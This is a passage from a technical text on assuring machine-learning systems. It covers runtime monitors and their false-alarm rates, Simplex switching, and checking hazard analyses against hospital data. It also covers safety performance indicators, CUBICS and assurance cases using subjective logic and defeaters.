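In more than half of the tests with new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed over 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, such as blurred or brightened copies.

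It also rejected many correct answers. One classifier was right on 94% of ordinary images, 80% after a moderate increase in brightness and 38% after an extreme one. Nobody can say objectively how bright an image must be to count as unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected all the moderately bright ones would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

The runway experiment had a similar result in artificial fog of medium density. The runway detector was still right on 74% of the foggy images, but the image-property monitor rejected 79% of the detector's correct outputs and 76% of its wrong ones, so it detected the fog but not the errors. With a medium "frosted" blur, the monitor instead accepted 84% of the wrong outputs.

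Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by the errors they find. They also suggest setting a monitor's limits without the training images that the classifier gets wrong, so that the monitor does not treat those images as examples of safe inputs. In their tests of one monitor, this raised the share of errors found from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

Unfamiliar inputs still warrant a response. The York review points out that a system may handle them safely, but that the safety case cannot guarantee this because it assumes a particular operating domain. An alarm for an unfamiliar input means that evidence is missing, which may justify slowing down but seldom an emergency stop.

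### False alarms when unfamiliar frames are rare

A hypothetical monitor, far better than those in the runway and traffic tests, flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and only 1% of ordinary ones. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the monitor would produce these results over a million frames.

| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%. In general, if *π* is the share of unfamiliar frames, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

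*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

At ten frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour. Its monitor therefore raises about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds, along with three or four correct ones. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be dangerous, and a human supervisor would soon ignore the alarms.

The same monitor would look excellent on a test set if half the frames were unfamiliar, because 99% of its alarms would be right. The York review recommends that engineers specify both a detection rate and a false alarm rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also need to estimate how often unfamiliar frames occur in service. For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the monitor could flag only about one ordinary frame in 10,500.

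### Combining frames

A real object usually stays in view for several frames, so the monitor can wait for more than one frame before raising an alarm. If errors in different frames are independent and the unfamiliar object is visible throughout, this makes the monitor much more accurate.

| Rule for an alarm | Unfamiliar objects detected | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 95% | 360 |
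| Three frames in a row | 86% | 0.04 |
| Two frames out of three | 99.3% | 11 |
| Three frames out of five | 99.9% | 0.35 |

Three out of five is better than a single frame on both measures, but it adds a delay of up to 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about five metres. If the unfamiliar frames come in runs of five, there is one such run about every 83 minutes, and about two in three alarms are now correct.

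But a monitor's errors in successive frames, like a detector's, are rarely independent. Suppose a tenth of the 360 false alarms an hour come from reflections on wet roads, each of which lasts two seconds and triggers the monitor in all 20 frames. There would be 1.8 such reflections an hour, and all of them would pass the three-out-of-five test. The test would then reduce false alarms to about two an hour instead of 0.35, and only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. If all the false alarms came in such runs, there would be 18 an hour, and fewer than 4% of the alarms would be correct. A window longer than two seconds could filter out the reflections, but the car would travel 27 metres in those two seconds.

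Misses can also persist across frames. If the monitor never reacts to one in 20 kinds of unfamiliar object, combining more frames cannot raise its detection rate above 95%.

Yatbaz and colleagues measured the benefit of using several frames on real recordings, with frames half a second apart. At 95% detection, using four frames instead of one lowered the false alarm rate from 82% to 76%. In a version of the monitor with more internal signals, using eight frames instead of two barely changed how well it ranked frames by risk. Errors that persist across frames, such as when a parked van keeps hiding the same cyclist, would have this effect, although the study did not measure how strongly the errors were correlated.

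### Switching to a simpler controller

A monitor can also transfer control of the whole system instead of rejecting one output at a time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the *Simplex* architecture, originally proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since extended the pattern to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

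The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. For the car at the crossing, the simple controller might only brake. If *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle, *v* the speed, *t* the braking delay, *μ* the friction, *g* gravity and Δ the time until the next check, the monitor must switch when

*d* ≤ *v*Δ + *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*).

At 30 mph on a dry road, with a half-second delay and ten checks a second, this distance is 21.1 metres. Until the car is that close to the obstacle, a neural network can control it in any way at that speed, because the brakes can still stop the car in time. On a slippery road with friction of 0.4, the distance is 30.9 metres. If the designers assumed a dry road, the monitor would switch too late on the slippery road, and the car would hit the obstacle at 18 to 20 mph. The switching rule depends on the same assumption about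 friction as the original safety analysis.

A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it can recover. If engineers estimate this region too cautiously, the monitor switches early and the high-performance controller rarely runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) addresses this with several verified controllers and a region that depends on the context. In simulations and on a physical robot, the system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults. The monitor also needs a rule for switching back to the high-performance controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it switches back once the system is safe and stable.

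Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, consider the evidence that this approach works in aviation compelling. Aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E. If the monitor and the backup meet level A, current practice may allow level C for the complex function they protect. For a function that uses machine learning, engineers would have to meet three conditions:

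- The function itself meets at least level C.
- The monitor detects all of the function's failure conditions, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the function can disable the monitor.

Fenn and colleagues think the third condition is achievable in principle by isolating the monitor, but are unsure about the other two. The monitor must also be able to detect what state the backup is in. Watchkeeper had a monitor, a switch and a backup computer, but the monitor could not detect that the backup was still in standby.

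*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as part of a research agenda, a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. Perception is the hard part, because the switching rule needs the distance *d*. If a learned detector supplies *d* and misses a pedestrian, *d* is the distance to whatever is behind her, and the verified controller never takes over. Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex vision tasks, so engineers can't simply write a verified pedestrian detector as the backup.

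### Assuring the monitor

One objection to the whole approach is that a monitor for a learned component may be as hard to assure as the component itself. Fenn and colleagues point out that many out-of-distribution detectors are themselves products of machine learning. If the switching logic must weigh uncertain evidence, it may need machine learning too, and assuring it would then be at least as difficult as assuring the original function. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves out neural detectors for this reason. Each would need its own training, assurance and ODD, and presumably a monitor for that ODD as well.

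One reply is that a monitor can have a much easier task than the component. Checking whether a car is on a mapped street takes a few lines of conventional code, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors based on such rules. This answers the objection for every limit that somebody has written down and the car can measure, but not for the child in the costume.

Engineers can also give the monitor its own sensor. In one design that Fenn and colleagues discuss, this sensor checks for conditions known to impair the learned function, such as poor light. The drawback that Jha and colleagues saw in separate checkers applies here too, because the monitor's picture of the street will probably be cruder than the car's own. That is a strong argument against adding a second, cheaper pedestrian detector, but it matters little for a light meter, which does not have to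 recognise anything.

Fenn and colleagues add that if engineers can specify the switching logic exactly, they may be able to prove it correct even when a neural network implements it. The braking rule above is specific enough for this, but a rule such as "switch when the scene looks unusual" is too vague.

An imperfect monitor can still be useful. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor flags half of those misses in time, the car fails to respond to one in 2,000. Engineers can claim that improvement in a safety case if they have measured it, but large improvements are hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that a monitor flags at least 99% of a detector's failures, engineers have to test it on about 300 failures and it has to flag them all. Those failures also have to be typical of the ones that will occur in service, but testers mostly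 have examples of failures they already know about.

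## Using operating data to correct the safety analysis

A runtime monitor has to act within moments on the latest readings, but engineers can later go back over a year of stored readings to look for mistakes in the hazard analysis itself. McDermid, Jia and Habli considered this the most novel step in their framework. Jia's doctoral thesis at York, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), explains that people rarely check a safety analysis against operation, so it is often "open loop", with little feedback to confirm or correct it.

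### Beta-blockers after chest surgery

The York researchers tried this step on hospital care, treating clinical practice as the "system". Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Patients who take them before chest surgery are at risk afterwards of *atrial fibrillation*, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Continuing the drug after surgery reduces the risk, but this can be difficult. For example, after an oesophagectomy, in which surgeons remove part or all of the gullet, the patient may be unable to swallow tablets for days.

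Jia mapped the pathway for food and medication after this operation, and the decisions involved in prescribing and giving the drug. Jia then analysed the hazards with SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which uses a fixed list of guidewords to help analysts consider how each step could go wrong. The results for the step "give the beta-blocker" might look like this.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible effect |
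|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient gets no dose | Nobody replaces the tablets with a form the patient can take | Atrial fibrillation |
| Commission | The patient gets a dose that staff should have withheld | Nobody checks the blood pressure first | Dangerously low blood pressure |
| Early or late | The dose comes hours after it was due | The ward is short of staff | A period without protection |
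| Wrong value | The dose is too large or too small | Somebody copies the tablet dose for an injection | Either of the above |

Analysts then decide which deviations are credible and harmful, and add controls for those.

To compare such predictions with practice, Jia used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. It covers more than 40,000 patients, but only those who had chest surgery and were already taking beta-blockers are directly relevant. Jia extracted variables to represent the hazards, causes and effects in the safety analysis, then used an algorithm to look for links between them.

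The algorithm can test the experts' list of variables and may find an unexpected link between two of them, but it cannot find a cause that was left off the list or never recorded. For instance, Jia names understaffing as a possible cause of medication errors, but MIMIC-III does not record staffing levels. The clinical advice came from Bradford, in northern England, while the data came from Boston. If the data contradict the analysis, the analysts may have made a mistake, or the two hospitals may work differently.

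### Learning the links from patient records

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows connect variables that depend on one another. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing to it. In *structure learning*, an algorithm searches many possible diagrams for the one with the highest score. A good score rewards arrows that fit the data and penalises unnecessary ones.

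Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2012), in *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure*, examine a popular score called BDeu:

∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ [Γ(*α*/*q*ᵢ) / Γ(*α*/*q*ᵢ + *N*ᵢⱼ)] ∏ₖ [Γ(*α*/(*q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ) + *N*ᵢⱼₖ) / Γ(*α*/(*q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ))]

Variable *i* has *r*ᵢ possible values, and its parents have *q*ᵢ combinations of values. *N*ᵢⱼₖ is the number of patients with value *k* for the variable and combination *j* for its parents, and *N*ᵢⱼ is the total number of patients with combination *j*. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

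The user has to choose *α*, the *equivalent sample size*. The algorithm in effect adds *α* imaginary patients, spread evenly over all the combinations, to the real ones.

Suppose 5 of 10 patients with low blood pressure after surgery get no beta-blocker, compared with 6 of 30 patients with normal blood pressure. If a link between blood pressure and getting no beta-blocker is as plausible beforehand as no link, the score gives these results.

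| Equivalent sample size | Better diagram | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No link | 1.7 to 1 |
| 4 | Link | 1.6 to 1 |
| 20 | Link | 2.7 to 1 |

The odds are weak in every row, but a diagram shows only whether the link exists. An engineer who saw only the diagram could conclude that low blood pressure matters, or that it does not, depending on a setting unrelated to the patients.

Silander and colleagues found the same problem in 20 public datasets. With extreme settings, they could get any number of links from 0 to the maximum of 36 in a dataset with nine variables. Ordinary whole-number settings from 1 to 10 also changed the result, producing at least two different networks for all but one of the datasets and eight for some. Even with 32,561 records, settings of 2, 4, 8 and 16 gave 28, 29, 31 and 33 links.

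Larger settings usually add links. *Learning networks determined by the ratio of prior and data* (2012) proves that as the setting grows without limit, the network approaches one in which every variable is connected to every other. Very small settings can also favour extra links when many combinations of values have no cases in the data, according to *Beyond Uniform Priors in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2017). Hospital data have many such empty combinations because few patients share the same operation, drugs and complications.

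Silander and colleagues recommend trying smaller and larger settings, although they warn that the results can be hard to interpret. For a safety analysis, it seems sensible to report how often each link appears across settings, and to ask clinicians about any link that appears at only some of them.

### From a link to a cause

The direction of an arrow can be as uncertain as its presence. BDeu is designed to give the same score to diagrams that imply the same independence relations. With only two variables, an arrow from low blood pressure to a missing dose therefore scores the same as the reverse. Other variables can sometimes settle the direction. Otherwise, analysts need to know the order of events or use medical knowledge.

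*Process mining* recovers the order of events. The software takes a log that gives a patient, an activity and a time in each row, sorts every patient's rows by time, and counts how often one activity directly follows another. The counts produce a map of the routes that patients actually took, which analysts compare with the planned pathway. A map of 100 patients might show 70 on the planned route and 20 whose drug staff stopped for low blood pressure, of whom 12 never started it again. A table of who got the drug would hide the difference between those 12 and patients whose first dose somebody forgot. (The times may still mislead, if a nurse gives a drug at eight and records it at ten.)

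The 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues combined process mining with structure learning, while the thesis used structure learning alone. For patients who had taken beta-blockers before chest surgery, the thesis also estimated how low blood pressure affected whether they got the drug afterwards, and how getting the drug affected atrial fibrillation.

Staff may be right to withhold a drug that lowers blood pressure when the patient's blood pressure is already low. A hazard analysis that counted every missing dose as an error would therefore exaggerate the hazard of wrongly omitted doses. It could also overlook the hazard that staff rightly stop the drug and nobody restarts it.

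Jia used the results in a safety argument about preventing atrial fibrillation, which emphasised omitted beta-blockers. Because a claim that patients receive their beta-blockers would be too simple, such an argument needs evidence that staff withhold the drug only for a clinical reason and reconsider once that reason has gone.

Estimating the drug's benefit is harder because the patients who miss it are often sicker. In this invented example, the drug has no effect.

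| | Got the drug | Atrial fibrillation | Did not get it | Atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Normal blood pressure | 240 | 48 (20%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| All patients | 260 | 56 (22%) | 140 | 44 (31%) |

In the last row, the drug appears to prevent nearly a third of cases. Analysts can correct for blood pressure, as they could for the season in the slippery roads example, but they cannot correct for understaffing in the same way if nobody recorded it. A short-staffed ward may miss doses and also be slow to treat the infections that bring on atrial fibrillation.

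Jia calls the results clinically meaningful, and they show that the method can run on real records. To show that it improves safety, a hospital would have to change its practice in response to a finding and then measure whether patients did better.

### Safety performance indicators

Structure learning searches for links that analysts may not expect. Engineers can also decide in advance which observations would count against the safety case. For this purpose, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), better known as UL 4600, requires *safety performance indicators* for vehicles that drive without human supervision.

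*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false, whether or not anybody was hurt. The smoothness of the ride through corners is an SPI only if it supports a claim about safety. "The camera misses 1% of objects" is not an SPI either, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives.

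In the Watchkeeper case, an indicator for the backup computer could have counted the flights in which Side B was still in standby after take-off, with a threshold of zero. The first such flight would have breached the threshold, even though the aircraft landed safely.

In slides on cars, Koopman (2021) divides the claim "System avoids pedestrians" into claims that the car detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around them, and stops if it cannot. Suppose the detection claim is that the sensors report people on a crossing from at least 25 metres away, with at most one exception in 10,000. If the fleet meets 200,000 people on crossings each month, a fleet exactly at the limit would average 20 late detections a month. It would have 29 or more by chance in 3.4% of months, so the engineers set the threshold at 29.

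In June there were 35 late detections. Every car stopped in time, perhaps because most were already driving slowly. But a fleet within the limit would have that many in fewer than one month in 500, so the engineers should treat the claim as false. The argument that the car can stop from 30 mph depends on those 25 metres. If most of the late detections happened at dusk, the company could lower the cars' speed then while it looks for the cause.

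Late detections are a *leading* indicator because they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, whereas collisions are a *lagging* indicator. Koopman and Kane give an example budget of one incident per 100 million km. A fleet that drives 50 million km a year and exactly meets this budget still has a 39% chance of an incident in any year, so a single incident does not refute the claim that it meets the budget. An alarm threshold of three incidents a year would cause a false alarm in 1.4% of years, but if the incident rate doubled, the fleet would reach that threshold in only 8% of years. If the rate of late detections doubled, the monthly count would reach 29 in 97% of months.

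This advantage is only useful if late detections predict collisions. UL 4600 therefore recommends comparing the predictions from leading indicators with later outcomes, and it does not accept lagging indicators alone, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains. The paper, written partly by researchers at Volkswagen companies, also points out that although a breach means the claim is false, the claim can be false without one. For example, the count of late detections leaves out people the car never detected.

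Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a car hits somebody and none of the indicators lower down in the safety case gave a warning, the set of indicators is incomplete. If the same indicator is breached again before the team has finished analysing the previous breach, the team is falling behind and may need to restrict the fleet immediately. If nobody can find the cause of a breach, the team needs better diagnostic data, and if a breach recurs after a repair, the repair did not work. These checks are sensible, but the first reveals a gap only after an accident, and the researchers had not yet tried them on a real fleet.

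### Failure rates when the situation is uncertain

A single indicator for the whole fleet can hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into situations, such as "fog, dawn or dusk", and keeps a separate estimate for each. The data for these estimates can come from *shadow mode*, in which a component processes real sensor data but does not control the car.

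If a detector has found *r* people and missed *s* in some situation, the estimated chance that it finds the next one is

(*r* + *aW*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*), with uncertainty *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

Here *a* is the estimate before there are any data, and *W* determines how much that estimate counts. The study uses *W* = 2 and normally *a* = 0.5. With no data, *u* is 1, and it falls towards zero as evidence accumulates.

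The car's situation may be uncertain, so CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their estimated probabilities. If the car estimates an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of dry weather, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues simulated 5,000 cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on those rates. They then tested an image detector on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images labelled by weather and time of day.

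| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated chance of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure does not show how poor the result in fog is. With only 22 people, the chance of detection in fog could be from about 10% to 44%, but even 44% is far below the 65% for clear days. An engineer could respond by collecting more images of fog or keeping the car out of it. The percentages do not directly measure danger, because a distant person hidden behind a van counts as much as one standing in front of the car.

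CUBICS can also combine the situations into one estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, this gives the same 65.3% as pooling all the images, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from having little data for some situations and not knowing exactly how common each situation is.

Neither experiment tested the method's most distinctive feature, dividing observations between situations, because the software always received the true situation in the simulation and took it from the labels in the second experiment. The researchers did test the effect of putting some of the clear-day evidence in the wrong record. They conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision.

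Their formula works less well for rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day evidence goes into the record for fog at dawn or dusk, it adds about 28 people found and 15 missed. The estimated chance of detection doubles from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. Dividing each observation between situations according to their probabilities has the same effect. If a car assigns a 99% probability to a clear day and 1% to fog, it adds a hundredth of each clear-day observation to the fog record. After 4,242 such observations, the fog estimate is 51%, although the car has met no more fog. Engineers could reduce the problem by ignoring very small probabilities, or by keeping a separate count of observations in which the situation was certain.

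CUBICS also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so years of good results can hide a recent decline. As with any detailed description of the operating domain, the number of situations soon becomes too large to manage, and most of them would have hardly any data.

### Missing reports, hidden hazards and untried conditions

All these methods count events, and the count depends on who reports them. Suppose a hospital has 100 wrong doses a year and staff report 10 of them. The hospital then halves the number of errors to 50 and makes reporting easier, so that staff report 30% of them. Reports rise from 10 to 15. An indicator based on reports would suggest that care had become less safe, and a manager could improve the figures by discouraging reports. An independent audit of a random sample of patients avoids this problem but takes more work.

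Successful interventions can hide a hazard in a similar way. Jia notes that a high proportion of hospital prescriptions contain errors, but that staff correct most of them before giving the drug. If 500 of 10,000 prescriptions are wrong and a pharmacist catches 98% of the errors, only 10 reach a patient. Without the pharmacist's check, all 500 would get through, but looking only at the 10 could make prescribing seem safe and the check unnecessary. A safety driver who brakes in time for a pedestrian can hide a hazard in the same way. Analysts should therefore count corrections as well as outcomes. For a car, they can also simulate what would have happened if the driver had not braked, though the result is an estimate because nobody knows what the pedestrian would have done.

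Operating data also come only from the conditions that people allowed. If a company keeps its cars off icy roads, ten years of driving will reveal little about how they would cope with ice. If doctors never give beta-blockers to patients with blood pressure below a certain level, no number of records can show what the drug would do to those patients. CUBICS would correctly assign ice an uncertainty of 1, but its combined estimate would hardly change, because ice would have almost no weight in it. A company using this estimate to justify winter driving would first have to collect separate evidence about ice, for example on a test track.

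## The assurance case: from evidence to a claim of safety

To show that a car is safe in winter, engineers need an argument as well as good results from an icy test track. In the assurance case, they have to explain why grip on the track indicates grip in town, and which dangers the tests left out. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for making such cases more rigorous, traces the requirement for an explicit argument to the 1970s. In the 1990s engineers began to divide the argument into separate claims, and two notations from that period are still in common use.

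### Parts and notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from York, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard, both present the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

| Part | What it contains | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is true or false | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (oval) |
| Reasoning | How lower claims support a higher one | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument (rounded rectangle) |
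| Evidence | Test results, analyses, records | Solution (circle) | Evidence (rectangle) |
| Context | Where and when the claim applies | A separate symbol | Usually part of the claim or its description |
| Assumption | Something the engineers accept without evidence | An oval marked "A" | A claim with no support below it |

CAE also has *side-claims*, which state what else has to be true for a step in the reasoning to work. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe five kinds of step, which researchers identified by analysing real safety cases. For a car at a pedestrian crossing, they might look like this:

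- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise. "Safe at crossings" becomes "stops before it reaches anyone on a crossing".
- **Decomposition** divides a claim, for instance into one about detecting people and one about braking.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, such as a prototype with the same brakes.
- **Calculation** derives a value, such as the stopping distance, from speed, delay and friction.
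- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a test report.

### A small case for a pedestrian detector

Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020) addressed this problem in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. Analysts usually start with a requirement for the whole car and work down to the detector. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), the car has to stop if a pedestrian is crossing, so the detector has to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position.

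Here is a small case for the car that has to stop within 25 metres from 30 mph.

| Part | Content | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | In this town, the car stops before it reaches anyone on a crossing | About the deployed environment |
| Context | Mapped 30 mph streets, in daylight, on dry roads | Modelled environment |
| Strategy | Argue separately about detection and braking | Assurance case |
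| Side-claim | Timely detection and braking are all the car needs in order to stop | Modelled environment (hazard analysis) |
| Claim | The sensors report people on crossings from at least 25 metres away | About the deployed environment |
| Evidence | Results on labelled test images | Modelled environment |
| Evidence | Late detections logged during supervised driving | Runtime data |
| Claim | The car can stop within 25 metres | About the deployed environment |
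| Evidence | Brake tests on a track | Modelled environment |
| Assumption | Friction in the town is at least 0.7 | Modelled environment |

The three claims are about the town, but all the evidence comes from models, samples or recordings. Every argument from the evidence to the main claim therefore includes a step that is an inference about the town from a description of it. Gaps between the layers weaken the argument at this step, but a diagram can make the step look as secure as any other.

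If the test images support only the claim that the detector finds 98% of people in individual images, the car could still hit somebody the detector misses, even with perfect brakes. Concluding that the car will not hit anyone is therefore an *inductive* step, meaning that the lower claims support the higher one without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be *deductive*, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are. The engineers could add a claim that if the detector misses someone in one image, it finds them in one of the next few, while there is still time to brake. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023) gives an example requirement of this form, that each pedestrian is correctly detected within any sequence of images.

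Deductive steps can be hard to justify. Engineers who argue safety one scenario at a time need a side-claim that their list of scenarios is complete to make the step deductive. In notes published by the research institute SRI, its computer scientist John Rushby writes that he heard of a set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents and the other half took 5,287. No evidence is likely to justify calling such a list complete, but engineers who attempt a deductive step at least have to notice the problem.

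### What a formal proof leaves open

Mathematical proof is the strongest evidence available for software, but it does not show that a description matches the deployed environment. Rushby explains that formal verification shows that one model, usually of the program, is consistent with another, usually of the specification. An assurance case therefore needs other evidence, alongside the proof, to connect both models to reality.

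If they have proved that the car's braking software meets its specification, they still have to show the following.

| What the proof leaves open | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|
| The specification describes what people need | Hazard analysis, review, track tests |
| The model of the program matches what runs on the car | Checks on the compiler, tests on the car's own computer |
| The car has the version that the engineers verified | Build and installation records |
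| The proof software is sound | An independent proof checker |
| The assumptions hold in the town | Measurements of friction and visibility |

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Cliff Jones on the first row. Jones wrote that, even in theory, people can only prove that a program satisfies a formal specification. Mathematics cannot settle whether that specification describes anything useful.

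Boeing, for example, added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down in certain unusual manoeuvres. In the original design, it acted only if both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the airflow were high. Boeing then extended MCAS to less extreme manoeuvres and dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could activate it in routine flight. A faulty sensor seems to have activated it in both fatal crashes. According to Rushby, the software behaved correctly as far as anyone knew, because the mistakes were in its requirements. A formal proof would only have confirmed that MCAS did what Boeing had specified.

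### How 99.5% becomes 98.76%

An assurance case also needs to show how test results relate to real-world performance. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments for AI-based systems. A hypothetical example shows how much this uncertainty can matter. Suppose a component passes 39,800 tests and fails 200. Its *recall*, the share of relevant objects it finds, is 99.5%, against a target of 98%. Sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of about 99.4% to 99.6%, so the component appears to pass easily.

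But some labels may be wrong, and the test images may not represent the places where the component will be used. Even small doubts about these two points could lower the estimate to 98.76% and put the lower end of the 95% interval below the target.

Engineers can make this adjustment with *subjective logic*, which Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) apply to safety requirements in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*. An *opinion* in subjective logic divides a total of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For *r* passes and *s* failures, belief and disbelief are

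*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The remainder is the uncertainty *u*, the same quantity as in CUBICS.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, explain a simple way to include doubts about the tests, known as *trust discounting*. If *t* is the belief that the tests are trustworthy, the new opinion is

*b*′ = *tb*, *d*′ = *td*, *u*′ = 1 − *tb* − *td*.

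Any belief or disbelief that the engineers no longer trust becomes uncertainty. The estimated recall is *b*′ + *au*′, where *a*, the *base rate*, is again the estimate before there are any data, usually 0.5.

In the next table, the trust values are 0.995 for the labels and 0.99 for representativeness. Like the test counts, they are invented.

| Opinion about recall | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate | 95% interval |
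|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.5% | 99.4–99.6% |
| With doubt about the labels | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2–99.8% |
| With both doubts | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3–99.9% |

The estimate falls by less than one percentage point, but the interval becomes about 25 times as wide. The engineers would have the same uncertainty, 0.015, after only about 130 tests that they trusted completely. Running four million tests of the same kind would hardly narrow the interval, because the same doubts would apply to all of them. Recall is still probably above 98% (about an 82% chance with these values), but the engineers cannot claim this with 95% confidence.

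The calculation can also help them decide what to do next. Checking every label to remove all doubt about them would raise the bottom of the interval only to about 97.2%. Removing the doubt about representativeness instead would raise it to 98.2%, so in this example a more representative set of images would help more than better labels.

However, the result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With the same tests and the same doubts, a base rate of 0.9 would give an estimate of 99.4% instead of 98.76%. The trust values are also often based on judgement. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) assess a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones. They add uncertainty because they may not know enough about the quality of the dataset.

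Herd and Burton tried trust discounting on a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction-site signs, a recall of 98%. Allowing for the small sample gave a recall interval with a lower limit of 95.6%, and allowing for errors in the network's probabilities reduced that limit to 94%. They then varied the share of operating conditions that the dataset covered. The lower limit was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage. They recommend assuming a recall of at most 94%, but add that researchers still need to test how well such intervals capture the real uncertainty. Until then, the method is better suited to comparing sources of uncertainty than to deciding whether a detector has narrowly passed.

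### Defeaters

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt part of an assurance case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, a log shows that the car failed to detect a man in a wheelchair 15 metres away.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as labels that leave out half-hidden pedestrians.
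- An *undercutting* defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. The test results may be accurate but come from a town with wider roads and better lighting.

Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, which aims for *indefeasible* confidence in the main claim. Engineers reach this confidence when they have searched for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, as long as the engineers have examined and consciously accepted them.

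*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out a procedure for handling doubts about an assurance case. Anyone may attach a doubt to any part of the case, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". That part then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main claim. The engineers then investigate. If the doubt is justified, they change the system or the argument, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. If the doubt is unjustified, they record why, so that the next person with the same doubt can read the answer.

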